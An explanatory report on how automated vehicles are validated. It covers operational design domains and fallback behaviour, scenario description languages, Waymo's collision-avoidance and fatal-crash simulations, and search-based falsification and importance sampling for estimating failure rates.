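A brief change in conditions does not necessarily take a vehicle outside its operational design domain. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 car that needs visible lane markings crosses a short stretch where they are hidden by using its map or following the vehicle ahead. When the markings later disappear for longer, it prompts the person in the driving seat to take over. A Level 3 system must keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request.

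The fallback is the response to leaving the domain or to a failure that prevents normal driving. At Level 3 a person performs it, often by driving on. At Level 4 the system performs it and brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car might pull onto the hard shoulder, turn on its hazard lights and call for help. It might also return to its depot or stop in its lane. If the driving computer has failed, a separate function may bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. SAE International doesn't count that as a minimal risk condition, because the driving system is no longer working.

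Waymo designs its cars to reach a minimal risk condition whenever they encounter situations outside their operational design domain. To choose where to pull over, the software considers the safety of passengers and other road users, parking law, congestion, free space at the kerb and detailed maps. California law defines the minimal risk condition more loosely than SAE International does, as a "low-risk operating condition" after the system fails or a human driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. The California definition doesn't mention stopping or leaving the domain.

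### Why stopping is not always safe

Suppose rain becomes heavier than an automated car's domain allows, and the car stops in its motorway lane just past a bend where drivers can see 80 metres ahead. A driver coming round the bend at 110 km/h travels 46 metres before braking, if reacting takes 1.5 seconds, and needs another 58 metres to stop under hard braking. Unless the driver can swerve, they will hit the stopped car at about 70 km/h. Driving slowly to the next exit might have been safer, despite the rain. Stopping on a level crossing or across the entrance to a fire station would also be a poor choice.

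SAE International lets a system weigh the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. German rules are less careful, requiring that an automated vehicle be removed from public roads immediately if its "risk minimal state" endangers traffic. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) call this contradictory, because even a state of minimal risk leaves some risk. The rule addresses a real problem, but a vehicle that needs towing can't be removed immediately.

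Vehicles in a fleet can all reach the edge of their operational design domain at nearly the same time. When fog covers a city, human drivers react differently from one another, but a thousand robotaxis with the same software and the same limit could all stop within minutes, perhaps in the way of ambulances.

Testing also has to extend beyond the domain because of the fallback. SAE International notes that a vehicle may operate outside its domain for a time while performing the fallback. If heavy rain triggers a pull-over, the car has to find a gap, change lanes and stop in that same rain. ISO therefore calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, including tests of whether the system can be started where it shouldn't be.

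### Conditions do not limit events

An operational design domain limited to dry urban roads by day still includes situations such as a child or dog running out from behind a parked van, or a cyclist riding the wrong way. Each can appear at any distance and speed, alone or with the others. The Santa Monica collision in January 2026 happened on a kind of road and at a time of day that Waymo's domain explicitly allows.

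ISO recognises the difference and assigns events to scenarios, which engineers describe separately. A domain can include the presence of pedestrians, but it doesn't specify what they will do. It can still reduce the danger they face. School zones are on ISO's list, so a developer could exclude them at drop-off time or set a lower speed there, which is directly relevant to NHTSA's question about Waymo's speed before that collision.

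Airport shuttles avoid most unforeseen situations because barriers keep people off the track. A robotaxi company can define its operational design domain, but other people may not behave as its engineers expected. Nolte and colleagues describe public traffic as practically an open world, in which developers cannot foresee every scenario. ISO also acknowledges that no practical domain definition will cover every condition or occurrence where a system is deployed.

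A car can therefore meet a situation inside its domain that it can't resolve on its own. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle reaches unannounced roadworks within its domain and can't find a way past, so a person at a remote centre gives it a new path. In another, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras and sees an empty bag. Adding "no unannounced roadworks" to the domain would help very little, since the car would detect the roadworks only when it reached them.

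### The same domain can have different failure rates

An operational design domain specifies which conditions may occur, but not how often. Restricting the domain sets some of the shares in the formula for θ to zero, but the developer still has to find the remaining shares.

Suppose a car has 0.1 serious failures per million miles on dry roads and 1.0 in rain (invented figures), and its domain includes both. It would have about 0.12 failures per million miles in a city where 2% of its miles are wet, but 0.28 in a city where 20% are wet, even though its software and domain are the same.

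Operators can also use less of a domain than regulators have approved. Waymo may restrict its service at certain times or in certain weather. This is sensible, but a company that takes its cars off the road during the worst storms will record few miles in them, so a low crash rate will be weak evidence that the cars are safe in "all rain".

### Some limits are hard to measure from a moving car

ISO calls for an objective measure of every condition in a domain. A car can check place and time with a map and a clock. Rain is harder to measure, especially if the limit is in millimetres per hour and the car is driving through spray from a lorry. A developer can allow heavy rain for up to two minutes, as ISO suggests, but when the rain starts nobody knows whether it will last longer than that.

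Ice can be worse, since a thin layer is hard to see and the car may detect it only once its tyres are on it. Waymo excludes "widespread" snow or ice but doesn't define "widespread" with a figure. A company can reduce the problem by keeping its cars off the road when a freezing night is forecast, but one shaded bend can freeze when the rest of the city hasn't.

A single fault can also affect both the driving and the check. If dirt on a camera makes the software detect lane markings that aren't there, the car may steer wrongly while the check still finds it within its domain. A separate sensor would help, as long as the same dirt or weather doesn't affect it. ISO 34503 requires developers to define conditions that a vehicle can monitor, but does not cover how to monitor them.

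### A new city, motorways and snow

When a developer enlarges a domain, some of the old evidence still applies. Brakes work the same way in San Diego as in San Francisco, and a detector that recognises pedestrians in one city will probably recognise most of them in another. But the developer has to show again that the system can handle the local junctions, signs, laws and driving habits. The mix of situations also changes, which changes the failure rate.

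The human benchmark also varies by location. Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes is nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a car with the same crash rate in both cities could be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix. One German provision accounts for this by requiring proof that a vehicle does not significantly endanger people beyond the risk typical of local traffic. Nolte and colleagues point out that the same regulation's wording on approving operating areas is much stricter and, read literally, requires that any danger to life be ruled out.

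Cars travel faster on motorways, and braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car's sensors must identify obstacles much further away. The fallback also needs a new safety argument, because stopping in the lane, which would only annoy people on a side street, could kill someone on a motorway.

Snow hides lane markings and kerbs, and it lengthens braking distances. If the available braking force falls to a quarter, a car at 50 km/h needs 48 metres to stop instead of 12. Snow can also occur with every other condition in the domain, so adding a single grade of snow to the 2,880 combinations counted above would create another 576, one for each pairing of road and light.

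Waymo justifies its expansion partly by experience, saying that its technology has proved "highly transferable to new environments". It says its staff study local driving and law before the cars arrive, and update the software where necessary. It also promises a "thorough validation process" before driverless service begins in any new area, followed by continuous monitoring and gradual expansion. These steps are reasonable, and the company's record across five areas supports its claim that the technology transfers between cities. But Waymo's statement of its domain includes no test results or pass marks for the validation, so an outsider can't judge from it how strong the case for Sacramento or San Diego is.

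The record is less useful for motorways, which are in Waymo's domain but not in its comparison with human drivers. If a tenth of a fleet's driving were on motorways, the fleet would have to drive 2.75 billion miles to collect 275 million motorway miles, the distance in RAND's calculation for deaths. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about 13 years. Motorways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so showing that the fleet matches human drivers there would take even longer.

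## How are traffic scenarios described so that they can be tested?

An operational design domain specifies conditions, and engineers describe the events within it as scenarios. A simulator can't run the sentence "a car cuts in ahead", so engineers have to translate it into positions, speeds and times. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel and colleagues, 2018) proposed functional, logical and concrete levels of detail. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) dates the first definition of a fourth level, the abstract, to 2021. Here is a cut-in at each level, with invented figures.

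| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional (plain words) | On a motorway, a car in the next lane moves in just ahead of the automated car. |
| Abstract (machine-readable) | The road has at least two lanes. The other car starts in a neighbouring lane and ends in the automated car's lane, ahead of it. |
| Logical (ranges) | The automated car drives at 80–120 km/h and the other car is 0–30 km/h slower. The gap is 5–50 m and the lane change takes 2–6 seconds. |
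| Concrete (fixed values) | The automated car drives at 100 km/h and the other car at 80 km/h. The gap is 15 m and the lane change takes 3 seconds. |

Experts can discuss the functional version easily, but two of them may picture different gaps when they read "just ahead". An engineer writes the abstract version in a formal language, so that software can find cut-ins in recorded driving or generate new ones on any suitable road. The engineer can make mistakes in this translation. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of a standard written by car makers and simulation companies, says the result often depends on the engineer's experience and interpretation. In one of the standard's own examples, the code requires at least two lanes and a cut-in on the right, while the explanation beside it describes more than two lanes and a cut-in from the left. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving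 Systems* (2021), a literature review, identifies a similar mismatch as a major source of gaps in specifications: the domain described in words differs from the domain defined by parameters.

The logical version covers cases of very different difficulty. In the concrete example, the gap closes at 20 km/h, so the cars would collide after 2.7 seconds if neither changed speed, and moderate braking is enough to prevent this. With a gap of 5 m and a speed difference of 30 km/h, they would collide after 0.6 seconds, before most people could react.

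Neurohr and colleagues also define the levels mathematically. A scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it. If S is the set of possible scenes and T a stretch of time, a concrete scenario is a function C: T → S, which gives the scene at each moment. A logical scenario is a function that maps each choice of parameter values to a concrete scenario. An abstract scenario is a formula in temporal logic (a logic for statements about order and time) and covers every concrete scenario that satisfies it.

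This definition of a concrete scenario suits a recording better than a test. In a test, the engineer can fix the starting positions and the other driver's instructions, but not how the automated car responds. If it slows down as soon as the other car drifts towards the line, the 15 m gap may never occur. The same concrete test can therefore unfold differently after a software update.

### Ten billion versions of one situation

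A realistic cut-in easily has ten parameters: the two speeds, the gap, the duration of the lane change, how hard the other car brakes afterwards, the lane width, the curve of the road, the grip of the tyres, the rain and the light. Ten values for each give 10¹⁰, or ten billion, concrete tests. At ten seconds a test, one computer would need about 3,200 years and ten thousand computers nearly four months. An eleventh parameter would multiply the number of tests by ten. The developer would also have to repeat all the tests for the next software release.

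Even this grid has gaps between its points. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work by Mori and colleagues in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any it included. Some points on a grid also describe impossible scenarios. A car that holds 5 km/h for two seconds covers just under 3 m, so a test that also requires it to cover 10 m in that time cannot run. Developers have to choose which versions to run, by judgement or with search algorithms.

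### Scripts, constraints and probabilities

ASAM publishes two scenario languages. The older one, described in ASAM's *OpenSCENARIO XML* (2026), organizes a scenario as a storyboard made up of stories and acts. Within these, each event has a condition that triggers it and an action that follows. For the cut-in, the condition might be that the automated car has come within 15 m of the other car, and the action a lane change lasting 3 seconds. The lane change then starts at the intended gap even if the automated car approaches more slowly than expected. Engineers can also replace the numbers with parameters and run one file many times with different values.

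The format is easy for software to process, but Schütt, Braun and colleagues (2021) found its syntax hard for people to understand or write by hand. In *SCEML*, they proposed drawing scenarios as graphs instead. ASAM also warns that the same file may give different results in different simulators. A passed test is therefore evidence about the car only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

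With the newer language, OpenSCENARIO DSL, the engineer states constraints and a tool fills in the rest. In an example from ASAM's *OpenSCENARIO scenarios*, a vehicle cuts in and must end up in the same lane as the car under test, between 20 and 200 m ahead of it. The tool can choose any distance in that range, so an unlimited number of concrete scenarios satisfy the description. Engineers can also reuse the description on a new map. ASAM's *OpenSCENARIO DSL* (2026) gives large-scale testing as the language's main purpose. The engineer has less control, however, because the tool chooses which of the permitted cut-ins the car faces.

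Scenic (Fremont et al., 2018) adds probabilities. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene from it. The simplified Scenic-style program below describes the cut-in, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second.

```
param weather = Discrete({'dry': 9, 'rain': 1})
gap = Range(10, 50)
slower = Range(0, 10)
ego = new Car on rightLane, with speed 28
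other = new Car offset by (-3.5, gap), with speed 28 - slower, with behavior CutIn()
require gap > 5 + 2 * slower
```

The first line makes the weather dry in nine draws out of ten. The next two draw the distance between the cars' centres and the difference in their speeds, with every value in each range equally likely. The fourth line puts the automated car, which engineers call the "ego" vehicle, at a random place in the right-hand lane at about 100 km/h. The fifth puts the other car 3.5 m to the left and the chosen distance ahead, and gives it a behaviour called CutIn, which the engineer would define separately as a lane change to the right. The last line discards any scene in which the cars would touch within two seconds if they were in the same lane and kept their speeds, which removes about one draw in seven. The 5 in that line allows for the length of the cars.

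A tester who sees 20 collisions in 1,000 draws can estimate a failure rate of 2%, but only for cut-ins distributed as in this program. To estimate the failure rate on the road, the tester would have to fit the ranges and weights to the operational profile.

### Where scenarios come from

Recorded driving shows what road users do. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) extracts scenarios from recordings made from a car's viewpoint and uses temporal logic to describe how the relations between road users change. But ordinary driving contains very few emergencies. A recording also shows only how other people responded to what the recording car did, not how they would have responded if it had braked sooner.

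Crash files contain emergencies, but Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, point out that the files have little detail on how the vehicles moved beforehand and that people underreport some types of crash. Almost all of these crashes involve human drivers, so the files contain few of the mistakes peculiar to automated systems. Experts can fill some of the gaps by working through combinations of road users, roads and manoeuvres, including unrecorded ones, but they will miss any that don't occur to them.

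In 2025 and 2026, researchers also used large language models to turn crash reports and plain-language descriptions into scenario code, which saves a lot of tedious writing. But a model can't restore details that the police left out of a crash report. The code may also run without errors and still describe a different situation from the one in the report, so someone has to compare the two.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

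Kusano and colleagues describe tests that Waymo built from recordings, crash records and expert analysis. The tests measure how well Waymo's car responds to emergencies that someone else causes, such as a driver running a red light.

The engineers began with a simple language for describing types of road user, their starting and ending positions, traffic signals, road features and manoeuvres. They combined these terms systematically, then removed combinations that were outside the operational design domain or that could not lead to a conflict. For example, they left out an oncoming car turning right while Waymo's car also turns right, because their paths don't cross. They checked the remaining list against national crash databases and videos of crashes and near misses involving human drivers, and added complications such as steep hills, low sun and parked vehicles that block the view.

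The engineers staged most of the scenarios on a test track, with drivers or mannequins, and recorded what the car's sensors picked up. They run the tests in simulation, where they can move the other road users closer or speed them up to turn a safely staged scenario into an emergency. They can also replay the recordings for each new software release. For situations too dangerous or impractical to stage, they simulate the sensor data as well. To check the simulator, they repeat about 70 scenarios on the track with soft mannequins and require that the simulation produce at least as many collisions as the track.

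When Waymo prepared to move from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, it kept the relevant Chandler scenarios and looked for differences in the new areas. In its recordings, areas with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. Fast scooters and skateboards passing close to the car were 17 times as common in the two new areas. Waymo added scenarios with pedestrians who break away from a crowd, scooter riders who suddenly leave a crossing, and a person who jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

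### The attentive driver who doesn't exist

Some of these emergencies are unavoidable, so Waymo doesn't require its car to avoid every collision. Instead, it compares the car with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a human driver who is sober and always looking at the danger, and therefore more consistently attentive than any real person.

The hard part is deciding when this driver would react. In a laboratory, a light comes on and the clock starts, but traffic often has no such moment, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains. Engström and colleagues proposed starting the clock when the first surprising evidence appears. In the cut-in, a driver expects the other car to stay in its lane. The surprise begins at time T₁, when the car starts to drift across, and is complete at T₂, when it is clearly moving over. The response time is then

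response time = a + b × (T₂ − T₁)

Waymo estimates a and b from human crashes and near misses, and can lower a to make the imaginary driver react sooner. It uses a lower value of a for emergencies involving pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those tests stricter.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared after about 0.3 seconds. Waymo also simulates the model braking while swerving to each side and counts the best of the three outcomes, whereas a real driver has to choose one manoeuvre. If the response time were one second (an invented figure), the model would need only to brake in the concrete cut-in above, and would match the other car's speed about 7 m behind it. With a 5 m gap, it would hit the other car before responding.

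Waymo avoids filling its test set with cases that the model handles easily or where it can't avoid a collision, because these wouldn't distinguish good driving from bad. It runs quicker and slower versions of the model through each group of scenarios, and adds scenarios if the versions' collision rates don't differ significantly.

The comparison covers only the emergency, because the model starts with the speed and position Waymo's car had when the conflict began, as in Waymo's analysis of the Santa Monica collision. This isolates the response to the emergency, as Waymo intended, but it is a serious weakness if people treat the result as a judgement on the car's driving as a whole.

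### Thirteen thousand scenarios

The set for San Francisco and Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest with another vehicle. Waymo divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the software could have no more collisions than the model, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. Kusano and colleagues report that it met this requirement but don't say by how much.

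Grouping the results prevents good performance around cars from hiding poor performance around cyclists. The car can still do worse than the model in individual scenarios, and the scores need interpretation. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one because it braked early and hard, whereas the previous release had braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since the group still met the criterion.

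Waymo also chose the scenarios for their difficulty and did not weight them by how often they occur, so the results can't be converted into a crash rate. The tests exclude sensor failures, emergencies that Waymo's car starts, and later collisions, such as a third car hitting Waymo's car after it brakes. Waymo examines failures with other methods, including hazard analysis and simulated driving based on old recordings.

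### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

A developer can also take its scenarios from real fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They obtained records for 92, of which 72 were suitable for simulation. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know what the work was for, reconstructed how the vehicles had moved. Waymo's software then replaced one driver at a time, in 91 simulations.

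The researchers timed the approach of Waymo's car so that it and the other vehicle would collide if neither reacted. If they had simply put the software in the original car, and the human driver had been speeding, Waymo's car would have kept to the limit and reached the junction too late to meet the other vehicle.

Waymo's software avoided a crash in all 52 simulations in which it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. This is less impressive than it sounds, because those drivers had made errors such as running red lights or drifting out of their lane, which Waymo's car is designed not to make. The simulations also don't include errors that only an automated car would make.

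The 39 simulations in which the software replaced the other driver are more informative. It avoided 32 of the crashes, 20 of them without hard braking or swerving. In four of the other seven, someone turned left across its path, and it made the crash less severe. The impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph in the best of these and from 43 to 35 mph in the worst. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crash. The reconstructions mostly left out other traffic, however, so some of the cars involved may have been easier to see in the simulation than they were on the road.

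That leaves 16 emergencies in which the car had to brake hard or swerve. In their 2026 paper, which Waymo first released in 2022, Scanlon and colleagues ran the attentive driver model through the same 16. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and the model 10. They estimated that the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%. A difference of two crashes is too small to prove much by itself, but the software also had the lower injury risk in all 16. The model's result suggests that an alert driver could have prevented many of these deaths.

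### What the vocabulary leaves out

Waymo checked its scenario set against road testing before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. When a test driver took over, engineers simulated what would have happened if the driver had not. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. The set did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of these, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not included. Waymo then added the missing scenarios to the set.

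Most of those could probably have been generated with the existing description language, which already had terms for cars, driveways and turns. The engineers had not combined these terms in the right way, and trying more combinations or using a better search might have worked. But a tool cannot generate a situation for which its language has no terms, however many scenarios it produces. In ASAM's example of an emergency vehicle cutting in, both "emergency_vehicle" and "cut_in" would first have to be added to the standard vocabulary, according to comments in the code. The language allows such additions, but an engineer has to know they are needed.

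The short program above could produce a million cut-ins, and in every one a car would move over from the lane on the left. To include a ladder sliding off that car's roof, someone would have to add the ladder, how it falls and bounces, and how it appears in the sensor data. Unless the program includes the ladder, any measure of how completely the tests cover the program's possibilities will leave it out too.

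## What can a search for failing scenarios show?

Nobody can run ten billion versions of a cut-in, so developers often use falsification, an automated search for a scenario in which a system breaks a stated requirement. Unlike random testing, falsification uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. If the system nearly fails, the tool can then try a slightly harder scenario.

An engineer first writes the requirement in temporal logic. A simulator then runs one scenario, and software converts the outcome into a robustness value, which measures how far the run was from breaking the requirement. An optimisation algorithm uses that value to pick the next scenario, and the search continues until a run fails or time runs out. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain that such a search can treat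 the car as a black box. The search needs the car's behaviour in each run but no knowledge of its software, so it works on systems too complex to verify mathematically.

### A search for dangerous cut-ins

Suppose the automated car must always stay at least 2 m behind the car ahead. If d is the distance between them, an engineer can write this as □(d ≥ 2), where □ means "at every moment". The robustness value ρ is the smallest value of d − 2 during the run, and a value below zero means the car broke the requirement.

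The automated car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when another car cuts in g metres ahead at 14 m/s. After 1 second the automated car starts to brake at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 6 m before braking starts and by another 3 m before the speeds match. The smallest gap is therefore g − 9, and

ρ = (g − 9) − 2 = g − 11

The optimiser receives only the value from each run, not this formula. A gap of 40 m gives 29 and a gap of 25 m gives 14, so the search moves towards smaller gaps. At 12 m the value is 1. At 10 m it is −1, which counts as a failure even though the cars stay at least 1 m apart. Any gap under 9 m leads to a collision.

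If the search can also vary the speed difference v, the formula becomes ρ = g − v − v²/12 − 2. A cut-in at 20 m is then harmless if the other car is 6 m/s slower, but causes a collision if it is 12 m/s slower. A search is most useful for finding such combinations when there are, for example, ten parameters, because nobody can see them from the list of ranges.

When a requirement has several parts, the software combines their numbers by taking the lower value for "and" and the higher value for "or". Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. They are safe if either distance is large enough, so the value at each moment is the higher of the two margins. If they are 700 feet apart horizontally and 105 vertically, the margins are 200 and 5, and the value is 200. The value stays the same if the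 vertical distance falls to 95 feet, so it can't guide the search toward smaller vertical distances. Engineers can reduce this problem by rescaling the margins, if they know the range of each one in advance.

### Why a search can stop too early

Suppose engineers add an emergency brake that decelerates the car at 8 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, but only when the gap is below 12 m. For those gaps, ρ is now g − 5.45. If the search range is 5 to 50 m, the only failures left are at gaps between 5 and 5.45 m, or 1% of the range.

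A search that starts at 40 m and accepts only small improvements will never get there. It stops at 12 m, where ρ is 1, because slightly smaller gaps give values above 6. This is a local minimum, worse for the car than the neighbouring points but not the worst overall. According to *Stochastic Local Search*, most falsification techniques are often ineffective on problems with such jumps or with several minima.

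Simulated annealing, a standard remedy, sometimes accepts a step that raises ρ instead of lowering it. It accepts an increase of Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), so a smaller β makes such steps more likely. With β at 0.5, it would accept the jump from 1 to 6.45 about one time in 15, and could then continue down to the failures. Other tools combine a coarse search of the whole range with a fine search around the worst points. Both methods improve the odds of finding the failures, but the engineer still doesn't know how many minima there are.

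### Tools for falsification

*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) describes two older tools, S-TaLiRo and Breach, that both use robustness values. They differ mainly in which version of temporal logic they accept. Both can search for inputs that change over time, such as the speed of the car ahead. Tools of this kind usually set the speed at a few moments and draw a smooth curve through those values, so they only have to search over a few numbers rather than every possible curve. As a result, they can't find a failure that needs a sharper change in speed than the curve allows.

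VerifAI connects this kind of search to Scenic, the probabilistic scenario language. It can draw scenarios at random from a Scenic program or choose them with an optimiser, and it stores the failing cases in a table so engineers can look for patterns. According to *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021), researchers have used VerifAI to find faults in an automated aircraft taxiing system and then retrain it, and to evaluate a complete driving system.

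Researchers have recently tried large language models as the optimiser. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) compares one such tool with random sampling and with the best tools from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification software. A language model might use the description of a system to suggest trying a late, hard brake, whereas an ordinary optimiser works only from numbers. But searching with a language model provides no stronger guarantee than any other search.

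### The likeliest failure

A search that only minimises ρ may find a failure that will never happen. If the algorithm controls a pedestrian, it can make them sprint, stop suddenly and leap sideways into the car's path. Engineers learn little from this, because no car could avoid such a person.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of movements that ends in a failure, so it needs a model of how probable each movement is. Researchers first used it on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how they tested prototypes for the US aviation regulator and reported the most likely near-collisions to the development team. They also ran a differential version of the search, which compared ACAS X with the system it was due to replace. After a software update, a developer could likewise search for scenarios that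 the old release handles but the new one doesn't.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each moment the algorithm set the acceleration of one or two pedestrians and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. A run without a collision scored −10,000, minus another 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end. Ending 1 m away therefore scored higher than ending 3 m away, and any plausible collision scored higher than both. Each unusual movement or measurement error also lowered the score slightly, so the search favoured collisions that departed least from normal behaviour.

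Koren and colleagues tried two search algorithms, deep reinforcement learning and a tree search. Both found collisions, but deep reinforcement learning found more likely ones in fewer simulation steps. The car used a simple driver model that ignored anyone not yet in the road, so it could fail to react in time when people stepped quickly off the kerb. They chose this unsafe model on purpose, and the experiment is evidence about the search rather than about real cars.

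Which failing scenario is most likely also depends on the model of the pedestrian. In this model, pedestrians on average keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction whatever the car does, but real pedestrians look up, hesitate and jump back.

The scoring rule adds another distortion. The penalty for a movement is log(1 + M), where M is its distance from the expected movement, measured roughly in standard deviations. One large movement with M = 5 gets a penalty of 1.8, while ten small ones with M = 0.5 get a total of 4.1, so the large movement scores better. Yet the ten small movements together are more than 70,000 times as likely under the bell curve that the model assumes. Corso and colleagues give a version that avoids this problem by scoring each movement by the logarithm of its probability.

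### From failures to a failure rate

Like other tests designed to find faults, a search doesn't by itself give a failure rate for the road. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester deliberately makes dangerous scenarios more common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate from N tests is

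P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all tests that failed

Suppose one real cut-in in 10,000 has a gap so small that the car fails. A tester who draws cut-ins as they occur in traffic needs about 960,000 simulations to estimate this rate to within 20%. A second tester, who gives half of the simulated cut-ins a gap that small and weights each failure by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, needs only 96. This example is unrealistically easy because the second tester already knows where the failures are. In practice, testers have to find them first, often with the search methods above.

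The estimate is correct on average only if the test can produce every kind of failure that occurs in traffic. Suppose the car also fails when the other car cuts in far ahead and then brakes hard, which happens in one of every 1,000 real cut-ins. If the test produces this situation only once in a million runs, a test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be eleven times too low. If one of the 1,000 runs does include it, that run has a weight of 1,000 and the estimated probability of failure rises above 100%. A very large weight is therefore a warning sign, but it appears only if the situation occurs in at least one run.

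Some methods try to learn the whole range of failures before estimating their probability. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) reports that a popular one, the cross-entropy method, may not work when there are many parameters or several separate kinds of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) instead builds a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts where the system fails. It uses this model to find failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the overall probability of failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents techniques from several fields in a common framework.

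Better sampling can't replace data on real traffic. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025), de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp used 2,916 cut-ins from motorway recordings to estimate how often a simulated driver would crash in such situations. They turned the recordings into probabilities with two standard methods. The first places a small bell curve around every recorded cut-in, and the second trains a neural network to reproduce the overall pattern. The estimated probability of a crash was about 40 times higher with the first method.

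Nobody can tell from these data which method is closer to the truth. Crashes happen in the most extreme cut-ins, and the recordings contain few or no examples of these, so each estimate depends on how its method fills in the missing cases. More simulations would make both estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

### Training the traffic to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues report the most striking speed-up in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated cars around the automated vehicle to cause crashes, while tracking the weights needed for an unbiased estimate. Their work builds on *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which found that adding a few hostile manoeuvres to otherwise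 natural traffic greatly reduces the test miles needed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because normal driving provides almost no information about crashes. In one experiment, 99.3% of the recorded moments were uncritical. Dense reinforcement learning removes these moments from the training data and joins up the rest. At each moment, the trained network then sets the probability that the most threatening car will make a hostile move. All the other cars keep driving as people do in recorded traffic.

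In the basic experiment, each test covered 400 m of a simulated two-lane motorway. With natural traffic, estimating the crash rate to within 30% would take 190 million tests, or 76 million km. With trained traffic it took 91,000 tests on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in about one test in 300 with trained traffic, compared with one in 6 million with natural traffic, so the estimate counted each crash, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash in natural traffic.

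Feng, Sun and their colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach a precision that, by their calculation, would have required more than 20 million tests on each in natural traffic. This is around 100,000 times faster, and a programme that would otherwise be impossible would take a few days.

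The result is impressive, but it holds for crashes of any severity and not for deaths, which are far rarer. "Unbiased" means that the estimate agrees on average with a simulation of natural traffic, so any error in that simulation carries over to the estimate. The experiments varied the roads and the behaviour of other vehicles, but not the weather, and the virtual cars weren't physically there for the real car's sensors to detect.

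Another weakness is that the method identifies critical moments by how likely a crash is within about a second. If the automated car had an odd fault, such as swerving at a harmless shadow on an empty road, that moment would be classed as uncritical and the surrounding traffic would stay natural. Crashes from this fault would then be as rare in the test as they are on the road, and 91,000 tests would probably contain none.

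### Many failures, one fault

A search can produce hundreds of failing scenarios that all have the same cause, so the number of failures is a poor measure of the number of faults. According to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, falsification methods tend to converge on a single kind of failure. In the cut-in example, an optimiser that has found the failure at 10 m can easily find others at 9.9 m and 9.8 m.

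Near-copies of a failing scenario can still be useful after a repair. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) varies a scenario that has already failed while trying to keep the same root cause. It runs each variant and separates those that fail for the same reason from those that fail differently or not at all. Engineers could rerun the first group to check that the repair fixed the fault and not just the one scenario in which they found it.

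The failures also have to be possible in real traffic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls the balance between exposing failures and staying realistic the central challenge in this field. Some researchers penalise scenarios in which other drivers break traffic laws. This removes many absurd cases, but it also removes cases the car will certainly meet, such as a driver running a red light.

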